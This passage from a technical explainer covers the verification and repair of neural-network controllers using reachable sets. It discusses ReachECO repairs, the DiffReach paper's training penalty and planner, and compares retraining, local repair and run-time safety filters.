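The docking proof starts from a larger region than the competition's and covers the more than 850 control periods until the spacecraft docks, whereas the competition covered only 40. It does not solve the competition's problem, because Kresse and colleagues trained their own controllers instead of verifying the competition's network. The third repair changed fewer than one cell in 200,000 but nearly doubled the size of the circuit.

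The car had no collision in 1,000 test runs, but the reachable set overlapped the unsafe set after three periods. Changing one decision was enough in most cases, but seven searches had to extend three periods ahead. The car hardly ever entered some of the repaired cells in test runs. Kresse and colleagues concede that these cells may correspond to rare failures or merely to loose reachable sets. ReachECO changes the controller until the proof succeeds in either case, so it may repair behaviour that was already safe.

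### Reachable sets in training and planning

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, from May 2026, describes a way to make failed checks less likely. Its tool, DiffReach, computes reachable sets on a graphics processor and computes their gradients, which measure how a small change in a network's weights or in a planned action would change the size of the sets.

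The robots in the paper have two levels of control. At the upper level, a planner uses a learned motion model to predict, in discrete steps, where a sequence of actions would lead. At the lower level, a small neural network turns the plan into motor commands several times per planning step, while the robot moves continuously. DiffReach can compute reachable sets for both levels.

Training normally minimises the prediction or tracking error. The paper adds a penalty:

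total loss = error + λ log(1 + V).

V is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over all steps and variables, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Training starts with one-step predictions and gradually extends them, because the sets of an untrained network quickly become very large.

Shrinking a controller's reachable sets with the penalty keeps the machine in a smaller region, but shrinking a motion model's sets changes only the predictions, which may then be too small. If the real machine amplifies small differences by 10 per cent per step, a range of 0.1 grows to 0.26 in ten steps. A model that wrongly shrinks differences by 10 per cent per step would predict 0.035. The prediction error in the loss discourages such mistakes but does not rule them out. In the tests, training with the penalty gave slightly larger errors and much smaller sets, which were closer to the range of trajectories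 sampled from the true dynamics.

To plan, the program samples many action sequences and computes the reachable sets for each, starting from a small box around the estimated state. It scores each sequence by its cost, plus a penalty if the sets touch an obstacle or grow too large. It can then improve the best sequence using the gradient of the score. The robot carries out the first few actions, and the program plans again.

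The experiments measured speed, tightness and success:

- **Speed:** For a discrete-time model, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a standard CROWN implementation, with slightly larger sets. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, it computed 100 steps in 0.2 seconds, and the position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from sampling.
- **Refinement:** Dividing one starting set into 8 pieces reduced the volume of the reachable sets from 92 to 28 and increased the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty gradient steps reduced the volume to 18 but took 108 milliseconds.
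- **Long horizons:** For the quadrotor's controller, 42 per cent of the computed tubes became infinitely large over the longest period tested. Dividing the starting set into 8 pieces reduced this to 24 per cent.
- **Planning:** One task was to push a T-shaped block around a forbidden region, and another was to fly a quadrotor around a sphere. With small disturbances, all the planners did about equally well. With large ones, the planner that used reachable sets succeeded more often. A real robot arm also pushed the block, planning about 10 times per second, or 5 with gradient steps.

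None of this guarantees that the robot is safe. The sets are sound for the learned motion model, which may not match the real block or quadrotor. The obstacle condition is also just a penalty, so if every sampled plan violates it, the planner still picks the one with the best score. Rejecting such plans would require a separate filter with a fallback manoeuvre.

### Retraining, repairing or filtering

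The remedies differ in what they guarantee and what they cost:

| Remedy | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on failed cases | none until a new check succeeds | training time, and behaviour may change anywhere |
| Training with reachable sets | none until a check succeeds, but the sets are smaller | a set computation in every training step, and slightly less accuracy |
| Local repair with ReachECO | safety of the repaired controller from the chosen initial states | a cell-based controller, few state variables, and a long search if the mistake is early |
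| Filtering at run time | safety with any planner, if the filter is sound and has a fallback | computation or stored tubes, and false alarms that block safe goals |

Retraining is the most widely applicable remedy, but the cycle of checking and retraining may never end. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, prove that it ends for some simpler models and that it need not end in general, but they could not prove that it ends for neural networks.

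Kresse and colleagues compared retraining with ReachECO on cruise control, giving both the complete set of lost states. Retraining produced a provably safe controller in 25 seconds but changed the action in 97 per cent of states. ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed the action in 8 per cent. When the lost states were unknown, they trained a neural network further with a reward for keeping its distance. The network still crashed from some difficult starting states at every stage of the extra training.

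A repaired controller is like a filter whose decisions engineers have worked out in advance. It needs no safety calculation while the machine is moving, which suits small chips. However, its proof covers only runs that start in the region analysed. ReachECO proved the second docking controller safe without changing any cells, but 4.4 per cent of test runs from a circle 130 metres around the dock broke the speed limit. Most of that circle lies outside the region analysed.

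Potok's planner partly fits ReachECO's restriction, because it only observes which map cell the drone is in and so picks the same goal everywhere in that cell. But it decides when the drone arrives instead of at fixed intervals, and a repair would have to cover every map of the fire. Because the planner keeps learning, a repair would also need a new proof after every flight, while a sound filter would not.
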